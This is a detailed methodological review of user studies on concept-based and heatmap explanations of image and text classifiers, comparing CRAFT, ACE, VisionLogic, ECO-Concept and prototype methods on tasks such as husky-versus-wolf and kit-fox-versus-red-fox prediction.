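None of this is likely to explain all of CRAFT's husky result. If concepts had given no help, the new group would have had to be 12 points better than the old one to produce the lead over Grad-CAM. The ACE group came from the same later recruitment and did no better than people who had seen Integrated Gradients in 2022. On the fox task, all the new groups scored below the old baseline, which would be surprising if the later recruits were generally better predictors.

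On the leaf task, by contrast, a difference of one or two points between the two sets of recruits would be enough to put SmoothGrad ahead of CRAFT. A new baseline group would have shown whether the two sets differed this much. Geng and colleagues later recruited one for the husky task, along with new groups for ACE and CRAFT, and got very different results.

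## A second comparison with new participants

To test VisionLogic against ACE and CRAFT, Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants. They recruited 531 people on Prolific, a website for research participants, and analysed the answers of 465. Each task had its own baseline and control groups, whereas CRAFT had previously been compared with people from an earlier study. Participants were paid $2.00 for eight to ten minutes, or $12 to $15 an hour, close to what the earlier participants earned.

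The procedure follows that of Colin and colleagues with a few changes. Participants could look back at all their training examples while predicting, instead of only the last five. They may also have studied more examples, because the 5, 10 and 15 images in the three learning phases could be running totals, as in the 2022 study, or separate counts that add up to 30. The experiment keeps the huskies and foxes but replaces the leaves with otters and beavers.

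In the results below, the accuracies for CRAFT and VisionLogic are worked out from their Utility scores.

| Condition | Husky group size | Husky accuracy | Husky Utility | Otter group size | Otter accuracy | Otter Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 | 68.2% | 1.00 | 22 | 89.0% | 1.00 |
| Control picture | 31 | 63.0% | 0.92 | 22 | 88.8% | 1.00 |
| ACE | 40 | 68.7% | 1.01 | 27 | 85.5% | 0.96 |
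| CRAFT | 35 | about 61% | 0.89 | 25 | about 89% | 1.00 |
| VisionLogic | 30 | about 85% | 1.25 | 18 | about 98% | 1.10 |

VisionLogic scored highest on both tasks. The next table gives its lead over each other condition in percentage points, with Bonferroni-corrected p-values from Dunn's test. No other pair of conditions differed significantly on either task.

| VisionLogic compared with | Husky lead | Husky p | Otter lead | Otter p |
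|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17 | .030 | 9 | .156 |
| Control picture | 22 | < .001 | 9 | .146 |
| ACE | 17 | .024 | 12 | .005 |
| CRAFT | 25 | < .001 | 9 | .031 |

### What the husky result supports

VisionLogic clearly helped people predict the husky classifier. The size of the benefit is less certain because the baseline group had only 25 people and individual scores varied widely. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain over the baseline is 7 to 27 points.

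The gain equals about 54% of the baseline group's errors, the same share as Grad-CAM's gain in 2022. VisionLogic's Utility is lower than Grad-CAM's 1.34 only because the new baseline group did better. The new study had no heatmap condition, so it can't show whether VisionLogic is more useful than an ordinary heatmap.

That comparison matters because VisionLogic's display looks a lot like a heatmap. Its boxes marked regions of the photograph without naming the feature or showing it in other photographs. VisionLogic finds features inside the network, but it mostly showed participants where to look. Its success is therefore better evidence for showing people where to look than for telling them which concept is involved.

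ACE made almost no difference on average, but its group improved a lot between sessions, from 60.4% to 74.6%, while the baseline group went from 65.7% to 70.3%. The control group improved just as much as the ACE group, from 55.3% to 70.0%, so the ACE group's gain is not good evidence that ACE helps people once they are used to it. Perhaps any unfamiliar picture distracts people at first, and they later learn to use it or ignore it. Individual scores on this task also varied most in the ACE group, with a standard deviation of 24 points, so the explanations may have helped some people and misled others.

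The instruction screen told people that if they saw no explanation image, they were "in the control group" and should try their best. Knowing this may have led the baseline group to put in less effort, which would make every explanation look a little better than it is. Any such effect was probably modest, since the group still outperformed its 2022 counterpart.

### Otters and beavers

On the second task, VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than no explanation. The abstract by Geng and colleagues correctly reports the improvement over ACE and CRAFT but omits the comparison with no explanation. That comparison is a higher standard, because ACE and CRAFT did not help.

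VisionLogic may still have helped participants, despite the p-value of .156. The p-value was about .016 before the Bonferroni correction, and would have been about .06 after it if the researchers had planned only the four comparisons with the baseline. There was also little room to improve. The highest possible Utility was 1.12, and VisionLogic scored 1.10, with its 18 participants making only about eight mistakes in 378 answers.

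VisionLogic's lead over CRAFT was significant and its lead over the baseline was not, even though CRAFT and the baseline had the same average. This is probably because Dunn's test uses ranks. Scores in the baseline group had a standard deviation of 17 points, which is large for a group averaging 89%. If three of the 22 people had scored 50% and the other 19 had averaged 95%, the mean and spread would have been close to the published ones. In that case, most people without explanations would have done nearly as well as the VisionLogic group, and a few who had misunderstood the task or were guessing would have pulled down the average. A rank test gives those few low scores much less weight than an average does. CRAFT's scores were less spread out, which suggests that more people had middling results.

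This suggests a second possible reason for VisionLogic's high average. Its group of 18 was the smallest in the study, and its standard deviation was only 3 points, so no one in it scored near 50%. The explanations may have helped people who would otherwise have guessed, or the group may have included no guessers by chance.

The task is a poor replacement for the leaves, which were unfamiliar to most participants. Many people can already tell an otter from a beaver, although Geng and colleagues describe the task as testing "the discovery of non-obvious strategies". The baseline group already scored 84.4% after the first learning phase. If the classifier had been wrong on half the test images, people who just named the animal would have scored 50%. Most likely, the classifier was right on most of the images and participants were naming the animal. A person could then score close to 90% without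 learning anything about how the classifier works.

### The control picture

The control picture used in 2022 did not depend on the classifier. Geng and colleagues also call their control picture "bottom-up saliency", but they cite the work that introduced the gradient heatmap, which earlier sections call Saliency and which is computed from the classifier. The citation may be a mistake, or the control group may have seen real but weak explanations.

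The scores don't show which it was. The new control group scored 0.92 on the huskies, closer to the 2022 control group (0.95) than to the 2022 Saliency group (1.06), but with about 30 people in each group, the scores are too imprecise to tell apart.

If the control group's pictures did come from the classifier, the experiment did not test whether an uninformative picture changes people's effort or attention. VisionLogic's 22-point lead over the control group would then be a lead over one of the less useful heatmaps for this task. This would not affect the more important comparison with the baseline.

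### How far CRAFT fell

CRAFT had a Utility of 1.53 on the huskies in the study by Fel and colleagues, who developed it, but 0.89 here. Both studies also tested ACE, which makes it a useful comparison.

| Husky task | CRAFT study | VisionLogic study |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 61.6% | 68.2% |
| ACE accuracy | 71.0% | 68.7% |
| CRAFT accuracy | 94.5% | about 61% |
| Highest possible Utility | 1.62 | 1.47 |

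A small part of the fall in CRAFT's score comes from the higher baseline. If the new CRAFT group had been exactly as accurate as the old one, it would have scored 1.39, which is still below the earlier score. The higher baseline also explains most of ACE's fall from 1.15 to 1.01, since ACE's accuracy hardly changed.

CRAFT's accuracy, however, dropped by about 34 points, far too much to be explained by which people happened to be in the two groups. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of slightly more than 4, and the drop is about eight times as large. Using a different set of test photographs adds uncertainty, but even if it added as much as in the invented example of an explanation that works on only half of all images, the drop would still be more than four standard errors.

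In the new comparison, the CRAFT group scored 7 or 8 points below the baseline. This does not show that CRAFT made people worse at predicting the classifier, because the confidence interval runs from 17 points below to 2 above and the corrected p-value was 1.0. The interval does exclude a benefit anywhere near the 33 points in the original study.

### Were the participants different?

The two studies recruited from different websites and may have screened people differently. Geng and colleagues removed 12% of their recruits, while the 2022 study apparently removed 37%, though the two percentages may not cover the same stages of screening. More lenient screening could leave more inattentive people in the sample.

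But inattentive people would have lowered the scores in every condition. The new baseline group did better than the old one, the ACE group did about as well as before, and the VisionLogic group reached 85%. A difference in participants could explain the CRAFT result only if it affected just the people who saw CRAFT, which is hard to believe.

Being able to consult every training example also does not explain why people who saw CRAFT did worse. That help with memory should make prediction easier, and may be one reason for the higher baseline.

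### Boxes instead of crops and heatmaps

A more plausible cause is that the two groups saw different explanations. Geng and colleagues displayed every method's concepts as boxes, without CRAFT's heatmaps. But the missing heatmaps could explain less than a third of the drop, because removing them lowered participants' scores by only about ten points in the study by Fel and colleagues.

The crops may have mattered more. The sample training screen in the new study shows the original photograph, one explanation picture and the classifier's output, with no crops from other photographs. If that was all the CRAFT group saw, they saw neither part of the original explanation. People can't tell from a box around some snow and part of a dog that the concept is snow, but several crops of snow would have made it obvious.

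Boxes are also a poor fit for this task. Snow often surrounds the dog, so the smallest box that contains all of the snow will usually contain the dog too, whereas a heatmap can leave the middle of the picture dark. If the classifier relies on snow, a participant who keeps seeing boxes with a dog inside them may wrongly decide that it relies on the dog.

Colin and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for a similar change. It simplified some explanations before comparing them with others, and they considered an explanation's complexity part of what an experiment should test. Giving every method the same display makes it easier to see which one picks the best regions, but the experiment no longer tests CRAFT as its developers intended people to use it.

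But VisionLogic's explanations also used boxes, and the participants who saw them did well. The display can explain CRAFT's failure only if CRAFT's boxes were also in less helpful places, which depends on how the researchers ran CRAFT.

### The classifier, the images and the settings

Geng and colleagues do not name the classifier in their human study. Their other experiments all use standard networks trained on ImageNet, which has classes for huskies, wolves, otters and beavers. If they used one of those networks here, instead of one trained on skewed photographs, the classifier may not have had such a simple snow rule, and crops of snow would have been less useful even with the original display. But the classifier evidently had some pattern that people could learn, because VisionLogic helped them learn it.

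The photographs may also have changed. Colin and colleagues released their data, so reusing the same images was possible, but the baseline scores suggest that at least some were new. On the fox task, which kept the same two animals, baseline accuracy rose from 60% in 2022 to 86%. Such a large increase would be very surprising if participants saw the same photographs and predicted the same outputs. On the husky task, baseline accuracy rose by less than seven points, which is consistent with old or new images. New images alone could not explain the reversal, because VisionLogic's participants faced the same task as CRAFT's.

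Geng and colleagues also do not report which layer or settings they used for CRAFT, so readers can't check whether the comparison was fair to it. A poor choice of layer may blend snow with fur, and a poor choice of crop size may put both in every crop. Some transformer layers also have negative activations, which don't suit CRAFT.

If the boxes mostly marked the dog, CRAFT would have worked much like a control picture that draws attention to the animal. CRAFT's score of about 61% is close to the control group's 63%. This is only a guess, but the participants' training screens would be enough to test it.

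I think the change of display and the way the researchers set up CRAFT together caused most of the reversal, but the published details aren't enough to separate their effects. An experiment could do so using the 2022 classifier and photographs. One new group would see CRAFT's original crops and heatmaps, and another would see boxes made from the same concepts. If the first group did well and the second did badly, the display would be responsible. If both did well, the cause would be the classifier, the images or the settings. If both did badly, the original result would be in doubt. Paying 30 people in each of these groups and 30 in a new baseline group would cost about $180 at the VisionLogic study's rate.

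### Each team's method came first

CRAFT scored highest on the huskies and the leaves when its developers ran the experiment, and VisionLogic scored highest on the huskies and the otters when its developers ran it. This could happen without either team doing anything improper. Researchers know which settings suit their own method, notice when its explanations look wrong, and choose a display that shows its strengths. They are less likely to put as much work into a rival method.

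VisionLogic's own result may also depend on an earlier form of the method, so the pictures in the experiment may differ from what the current procedure would produce. Geng and colleagues have rewritten much of the paper since first posting it in 2025. In an earlier version, which reports the same participant groups, they present VisionLogic as a way of extracting logical rules from a network and specify that participants saw the image regions without the rules.

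ACE is the only concept extraction method that both teams tested and neither developed. In the first study, it raised accuracy over the baseline by nine points on the huskies and three on the leaves. In the second, it raised accuracy by half a point on the huskies and lowered it by three points on the otters. These modest, inconsistent effects may be closer to what to expect from an off-the-shelf concept method than either team's result for its own method. A fairer comparison would have the developers of each method prepare its explanations for the same classifier and photographs, and have researchers with no method in the comparison recruit and test the participants.

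## The fox task, and what predicts whether an explanation helps

In the third task, people predict whether a network will label a photograph "kit fox" or "red fox". No explanation has helped them do it. The table gives the mean over three sessions for each of three studies, by Colin and colleagues, Fel and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues. The first two studies share a baseline.

| Explanation | Accuracy, first two studies | Utility | Accuracy, third study | Utility |
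|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.9% | 1.00 | 85.7% | 1.00 |
| Control picture | 56.1% | 0.94 | 79.7% | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 60.0% | 1.00 | | |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.7% | 0.98 | | |
| Gradient × Input | 56.7% | 0.95 | | |
| SmoothGrad | 55.6% | 0.93 | | |
| Occlusion | 55.4% | 0.92 | | |
| Grad-CAM | 53.7% | 0.90 | | |
| Concepts-only CRAFT | 52.8% | 0.88 | | |
| CRAFT | 52.2% | 0.87 | 78.5% | 0.92 |
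| ACE | 47.0% | 0.78 | 80.0% | 0.93 |
| VisionLogic | | | 83.8% | 0.98 |

The eight conditions in the 2022 study did not differ significantly (F(7, 233) = 1.26, p > .05). The differences among the five conditions in the third study narrowly missed significance (Kruskal-Wallis test, p = .058), and the baseline scored highest. The developers of CRAFT and VisionLogic were reporting failures of their own methods here, so this result does not raise the conflict of interest that their husky scores do.

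### People who saw concepts did no better than guessing

ACE's 31 participants got 306 of 651 answers right, or 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that ACE taught people a backwards rule.

The gap between ACE and the baseline is harder to dismiss. The published *F* implies that individual scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 11 points, by the same calculation as for the huskies and leaves. The ACE group scored 13 points below the baseline, and that standard deviation gives a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 19 points. The two CRAFT groups scored seven or eight points below the baseline, with intervals from about 1 to 14. Together, the 79 people who saw concepts got 835 of 1,659 answers right, or 50.3%.

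Part of the puzzle is why people without explanations reached 60%, when anyone who simply named the animal should have scored 50%, because the network was wrong on half of the pictures. The baseline group scored 59% after both five and 15 training images, so its members probably weren't working out a rule. More likely, they named the animal and misidentified some of the same photographs as the network did, and a modest overlap in errors is enough to produce 60%. The instructions encouraged this approach, since Colin and colleagues told participants that the AI made mistakes but not that it was wrong half the time.

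A person who has studied concepts may stop naming the animal and try to apply a rule instead. If the rule is unrelated to the network's output, accuracy falls to 50%, which is what the concept groups scored. Because the baseline was reused, it is also possible that the later recruits were worse at the fox task, though people recruited in the same way did very well with CRAFT on the huskies.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the heatmap groups' scores. Participants with Grad-CAM took 269 seconds on the foxes, compared with 169 on the huskies. The three slowest of the six heatmap groups also had the three lowest scores. Those scores are too close together to be strong evidence, but the pattern suggests people struggling with the pictures more than people ignoring them.

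There is also little sign that a few participants worked out the task while the rest failed. If everyone had a 57% chance of answering each of the 21 questions correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 10.8 points, almost exactly the estimated spread. On the husky task, the estimated spread was 14 points, as one would expect if some people found the snow rule and others didn't.

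### The third study used an easier set of foxes

A baseline of 86% is very hard to reach if the classifier is wrong on half of the photographs. To reach 86%, someone who correctly identified every fox that the classifier got right would also have to misidentify 71% of the ones it got wrong. The baseline group might have learned the classifier's rule, but it was already scoring 84% after the first session and returned to 84% in the last.

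The simplest explanation is that the classifier was right on most of the images. Geng and colleagues say they followed the 2022 design, but they don't mention balancing correct and incorrect outputs in their description of the experiment. If the classifier had been right on 18 of the 21 test photographs, a person who could tell the two foxes apart but knew nothing about the classifier would have scored 85.7%, the same as the baseline average.

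If so, the task was no longer mainly about mistakes, and the best strategy was to ignore the explanation and name the animal. The highest possible Utility was also lower, at 1.17 compared with 1.67 in the earlier studies, which left less room to improve.

The ACE, CRAFT and control groups all scored six or seven points below the baseline. None of these differences is significant after correction for ten comparisons, although all three p-values are below .05 before it. The control pictures lowered scores about as much as the concepts did, which suggests that the pictures distracted people. The VisionLogic group scored within two points of the baseline, with a confidence interval from about 7 points below to 3 above, so VisionLogic probably gave no sizeable benefit.

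### "Where" and "what"

Colin and colleagues attribute the fox result to heatmaps showing which regions of an image influence the network's prediction, but not which features in those regions it uses. The missing information matters little when the heatmap highlights a snowy background, but it is important when the highlighted regions are the ears of two similar foxes.

If this is right, heatmaps should help less when the highlighted regions of the two classes look more alike. To test this, the researchers cut out the patches each heatmap method marked as most important and compared those from one class with those from the other. They measured the difference with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's activations to approximate how different two patches look to people. The similarity score is 1 minus the LPIPS value.

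| Task | Similarity, six heatmap methods | Utility, same methods |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies | 0.241 to 0.309 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves | 0.277 to 0.440 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Foxes | 0.378 to 0.410 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Across the 18 combinations of method and task, the published scores have a correlation of about −0.75. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, however faithful or simple the heatmaps are.

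Integrated Gradients is a counterexample to the suggested cut-off. On the leaves, its similarity was 0.411, slightly above every fox score, yet it helped people significantly. Gradient × Input had the highest similarity of all, 0.440, also on the leaves, and its Utility was still 1.05, though that gain was not significant.

The correlation is less informative than its 18 points suggest, because they come from only three tasks. The fox task differs from the others in several ways, including the network and the kind of mistakes it makes, and any of these differences would correlate with low Utility just as well. Similarity also depends on the heatmap, not only on the animals. Grad-CAM had the lowest similarity on the huskies, presumably because it marked solid areas of snow and grass, while a speckled map would also include bits of dog and wolf. If so, low similarity partly reflects a good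 heatmap, and is weaker evidence about whether people need to be told "what".

### Why concepts did no better

If people failed on the foxes because nobody told them what the network detected, concept explanations should have helped. Fel and colleagues present CRAFT as supplying both "what" and "where", and the fox task was the most direct test of that idea. They conclude only that "additional work is required".

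One likely reason is that the concepts describe a class, when participants need the difference between two classes. CRAFT extracts its concepts from images that the network assigned to a single class. Suppose that a photograph contains one unit of "pointed ear", which adds 3 to the red fox score and 3 to the kit fox score, and one unit of "reddish fur", which adds 1 to the red fox score only. If importance means the effect on the red fox score, the variances are 9/12 for ears and 1/12 for fur, so the Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. But the choice between the two foxes depends on

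red fox score − kit fox score = (3 − 3) × ears + (1 − 0) × fur.

The ears cancel out, and the indices for this difference are 0 and 1. Studying the top concept on the list can't help a participant.

The same problem would be milder on the husky task, because features that wolves and huskies share don't help a classifier built to separate the two. A network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes must also distinguish foxes from teapots and lorries, so it relies heavily on features common to all foxes.

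VisionLogic goes some way towards a contrast, because it keeps adding features until the predicted class beats every other class. Geng and colleagues also write out how much feature *j* contributes to the lead of class *c* over class *k*:

(*W*꜀ⱼ − *W*ₖⱼ)*z*ⱼ.

However, VisionLogic ranks features by *W*꜀ⱼ*z*ⱼ, their contribution to the predicted class alone, so a feature that both foxes share can still rank first. In Geng and colleagues' example fox photographs, two features both correspond to ears. A box around the ears in every training image would show participants where to look, but they would still have to work out how the ears differ.

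The other likely reason is that the network's mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs. Snow explains the husky classifier's correct and incorrect outputs equally well. For the fox task, the researchers deliberately picked photographs in which the true animal no longer predicts the output. The output then depends on whatever misled the network in each picture, which might be sandy ground in one, a young animal in another and an odd camera angle in a third. Even a perfect explanation of each error would not help anyone predict the next one. The spread of scores fits this account, since hardly anyone seems to have found a rule under any condition.

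These two explanations call for different remedies, and the human results don't distinguish between them. CRAFT gives the amount of each concept in every photograph, so a researcher could check by computer whether a short rule based on a few concepts predicts the network's output on the test images. If no such rule exists, changing the display would be pointless, but if one does, the researcher could show a new group of participants concepts chosen to distinguish the two foxes.

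How the concepts look to participants may matter too. Fel and colleagues suggest using image-captioning software to describe each set of crops in words. A caption such as "large pale ears" might convey a contrast that someone would miss in a handful of crops, if the caption correctly described what the network had detected.

### Faithfulness and complexity as predictors

Researchers often judge heatmaps by faithfulness, meaning how accurately the map reflects what the network used. Colin and colleagues checked whether low faithfulness could explain the failure on the foxes. Their main measure, Deletion, removes an image's pixels in the heatmap's order of importance and tracks the network's score for the class. If the heatmap ranks the right pixels highest, the score drops sharply early on.

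Faithfulness on the foxes was no lower than expected from the other tasks, and it did not predict Utility. On the huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Colin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more measures, which predicted Utility no better. Insertion adds important pixels instead of removing them, and μFidelity checks whether removing random groups of pixels lowers the score in proportion to their stated importance.

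Faithfulness may still matter. Removing pixels means replacing them, for example with black, and a method that uses the same replacement internally gets an unearned advantage in the faithfulness score. Baer and colleagues add that the heatmap methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and that their faithfulness scores often differed only slightly. The experiment could therefore have missed a real effect of faithfulness.

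The complexity of the heatmaps was a slightly better predictor of whether an explanation helped. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the picture, but no one can compute it in general, so Colin and colleagues used the size of the heatmap as a compressed JPEG file. On the huskies, simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful. On the leaves, the result was inconclusive. The fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain why they didn't help.

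Even the husky result may have little to do with simplicity itself. A heatmap made of a few smooth blobs compresses well, but smooth blobs also suit a classifier that relies on the background.

### Varying correctness on purpose

In their experiment with peaks and valleys hidden in wobbly curves, Baer and colleagues avoided these confounds by varying only the correctness of one kind of heatmap. They had built the curves themselves, so they knew exactly which stretch of 30 points, out of 200, mattered in each one. They shifted the highlighted stretch left or right until it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the real one. At 70%, the heatmap was off by only nine points.

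The participants came from Prolific, lived in the UK or the US, and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw only one level of correctness. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

| Overlap with the real feature | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
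| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Correctness clearly affected accuracy, which was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than at 100% (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55% than at 100% (9.0 to 24.0). Accuracy was also 8.1 points lower at 70% than at 85% (1.9 to 14.2).

Lowering heatmap correctness from 70% to 55% did no meaningful further harm, so Baer and colleagues infer a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. Nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75% of the test curves right. During training, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose reliably above chance, and it did so by the seventh curve.

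The threshold probably depends on the task. A nine-point shift is serious when the feature is a narrow bump and the neighbouring bumps look much the same, but a heatmap over a field of snow would still be mostly on snow after a proportionally similar shift. Overlap with a known region is also a different measure from Deletion, and Baer and colleagues leave open whether the two capture the same property.

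Their results are compatible with the 2022 results. A large loss of correctness can ruin an explanation, while the smaller differences between established heatmap methods may matter less than how the maps look. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where the relevant feature was, not what it was. More than half of the people who saw one predicted poorly, even though the feature was just a peak or a valley, which are much easier to tell apart than two foxes' ears.

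Baer and colleagues propose running the same kind of experiment on concept explanations. Researchers would need another way to vary correctness, perhaps by replacing some of the crops with crops of the wrong concept. The study should also include a group that sees no explanations. Baer and colleagues had no such group, so they can't tell whether a heatmap with 70% overlap is useless or worse than no explanation, as the concepts seem to have been in the fox task.

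## Studies in which people see the concepts while predicting

In the husky, leaf and fox experiments, participants predicted without an explanation of the test image. In the other main design, they see that explanation while they predict. For the husky in the snowy yard, the explanation might be "snow +3, fur −1", with positive numbers counting towards "wolf". A participant who adds these up will answer "wolf" without having studied any other photograph, and may not know how the classifier will label the next one.

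Researchers also call this forward simulation, so the term is used for tests of two different abilities. When people can see the explanations while predicting, the test measures whether they can read an explanation and apply it. Their scores depend heavily on how much they have to work out themselves from the display.

### ECO-Concept on beer reviews and news

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, tested their own text classifier, ECO-Concept. It learns 20 concepts during training, each of which picks out certain words in a text. The class scores are a weighted sum,

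*ŷ* = *Wt*,

where *t* lists how strongly each concept appears in the text and *W* holds each concept's weight for each class. To make the concepts easier to understand, one language model summarises each concept from ten examples, and a second uses the summary to mark related words in other texts. Training then penalises concepts whose words differ from the marked ones.

The comparison included three methods by other researchers. Cockatiel factorises a network's activations, much as CRAFT does. Concept-Shap looks for a complete set of concepts, and ProtoTEx is a classifier that compares texts with learned prototypes. The classifiers labelled beer reviews positive or negative in one task and sorted news articles into four topics in the other.

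Sun and colleagues chose 20 texts per task, on which every method's classifier was right 80% to 90% of the time. Participants first classified the texts without explanations. They then saw one method's explanations, predicted the model's outputs and rated their confidence.

| Explanation | Beer accuracy | Beer confidence | News accuracy | News confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
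| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

ECO-Concept narrowly came first on both tasks. Three people answered each question, so each method has 60 answers per task, which fits the published percentages. ECO-Concept therefore beat Cockatiel by one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news. The 24 participants were probably split evenly across the eight combinations of four methods and two tasks, with three people in each, so a single careless reader could have changed the ranking. Sun and colleagues report no significance test for these results.

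They also conclude that their explanations increase people's trust in the model's predictions, but the confidence ratings give little support for this. With ECO-Concept, confidence rose by 0.11 on the news and fell by 0.07 on the beer reviews. Every method lowered confidence on the beer reviews while raising accuracy, perhaps because people are surer of what a review means than of how a model will classify it.

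### How much of the gain could be leakage

Leakage could account for all of ECO-Concept's gain. Participants saw each concept's contribution to the classes, rescaled to be easier for non-experts to understand. Before rescaling, the contributions add up to the class scores. Suppose a beer review gets +0.5 for "fruity aroma" and −0.2 for "thin body". The total is positive, so the output is "positive". A participant could work this out without reading the review or the concept names.

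The beer scores suggest that participants read the classifier's answer off the display. The classifier was wrong on two to four of the 20 reviews, so someone who judged every review correctly would have matched it 80% to 90% of the time. With ECO-Concept's explanations, participants gave only one wrong answer in 60, so they anticipated nearly all of the classifier's mistakes. Those mistakes are hard to predict from the text of a review but easy to see in the contributions.

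On the news articles, however, participants got eight of 60 answers wrong. Contributions to four topics are harder to compare than contributions to two, and people may have ignored them when an article was obviously about sport. Concept-Shap added only 2.5 points on the beer reviews, so showing people some concepts and numbers was not enough to improve their predictions much. Concept-Shap explains a separate network after training, and its contributions need not add up to that network's output.

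Another weakness of the comparison with no explanation is that participants classified the texts in the first round and predicted a model's outputs in the second, so part of the gain may come from the change of task. Sun and colleagues do not say whether they scored the first round against the model's outputs or the true labels.

Another group could have seen the contributions without the concept names. If that group had done as well, the concepts themselves would have added nothing. A final round of new texts without explanations would have shown whether participants had learned anything about the classifier.

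### When participants have to find the concepts themselves

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had participants do more of the work themselves. They tested a general form of explanation, a weighted list of concepts, and were not promoting a new method. The classifier sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, but participants chose among only four.

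Each class came with a list of concepts and weights. One list for "bedroom" begins with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for a sofa. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and the interface added up the weights for each class. A photograph containing a bed and a sofa would score 4.2 − 1.3 = 2.9 for "bedroom". If the participant overlooked the bed, the score would drop to −1.3.

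A comparison group saw no concepts, only ten example images that the classifier had assigned to a given class.

| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

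Guessing would give 25%, so all four groups did much better than chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the concept groups' accuracies using the class with the highest total from each participant's ticks, not the participants' own final answers. They also used only photographs for which a correct set of ticks leads to the classifier's output. Anyone who identified every concept correctly would therefore score 100%, so the shortfall of about 35 points comes entirely from errors in recognising concepts.

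People's accuracy hardly changed as the lists of concepts got longer, even though they recognised a smaller share of the concepts. The extra concepts probably had little effect on the total scores. In a 37-concept explanation of one "bedroom" output, the 26 smallest weights are all 0.6 or less, while the weight for the bed is 4.2.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over example images. The difference between eight concepts and example images was 4.8 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −11 to +20 points, so the study was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. Still, the concept groups had considerable help, because the interface did their arithmetic and the choice of photographs guaranteed that the explanations were right.

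### Prototypes, and whose idea of similarity counts

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same Princeton laboratory, used prototypes, which resemble the example crops in a concept explanation. It tested two bird classifiers, deliberately chosen from the work of researchers outside the team. ProtoPNet compares regions of a photograph with stored patches from training images and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. ProtoTree works through a decision tree, checking at each step whether the photograph contains a particular prototype.

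For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matched patches for four species, rated how similar each pair looked and chose a species. For ProtoTree, they saw the classifier's path down to the last two decisions and made those decisions themselves, which left four possible species. Fifty people took each test. They chose the classifier's output 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. If ProtoTree's two remaining decisions were independent and equally hard, people would have made each one correctly about 58% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

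In the ProtoPNet task, participants had to pick the correct species; only in the heatmap task did they have to predict the classifier's output. The researchers used photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so the two answers were the same, and a keen birdwatcher could have done well without looking at a prototype. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations based on parts of birds, avoids this problem by scoring participants' knowledge of the bird separately from their predictions of the model.

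Participants in the ProtoPNet task seem to have understood the procedure, since they gave the species they chose an average similarity rating of 2.9 out of 4 and the others 2.1. But their rankings of the prototypes did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's, and in a companion task the correlation with ProtoTree's rankings was 0.06.

Showing participants the classifier's similarity scores would have removed this difficulty. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a different test, criticises HIVE for hiding the scores and for sorting the prototypes by class, since many of these classifiers work differently. The complaint about realism is reasonable, but if participants could see all of ProtoPNet's scores and weights, they could add them up, and the test would have the same leakage problem as ECO-Concept's.

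### Agreeing with a model whose output is on the screen

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) showed participants the model's output. They studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-defined concepts and then calculate the label from those predictions. Some participants could also move sliders to change the concept values, and the model updated its label to match.

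Twelve dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth), with the model as a second opinion. Its concepts included "plaque" and "scale". In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack while a model suggested moves using concepts such as the total value of their cards.

Furby and colleagues measured how often a person's choice matched the model's label, as a proxy for trust. Blackjack players who saw concepts agreed with the more accurate of two models 84.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% for players who saw only its suggested moves. With the less accurate model, the figures were 73.9% and 70.4%. A one-tailed test comparing players with and without concepts gave p = .036. However, the published standard errors suggest that the analysis treated every move as independent, even though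 each group had only about 13 players.

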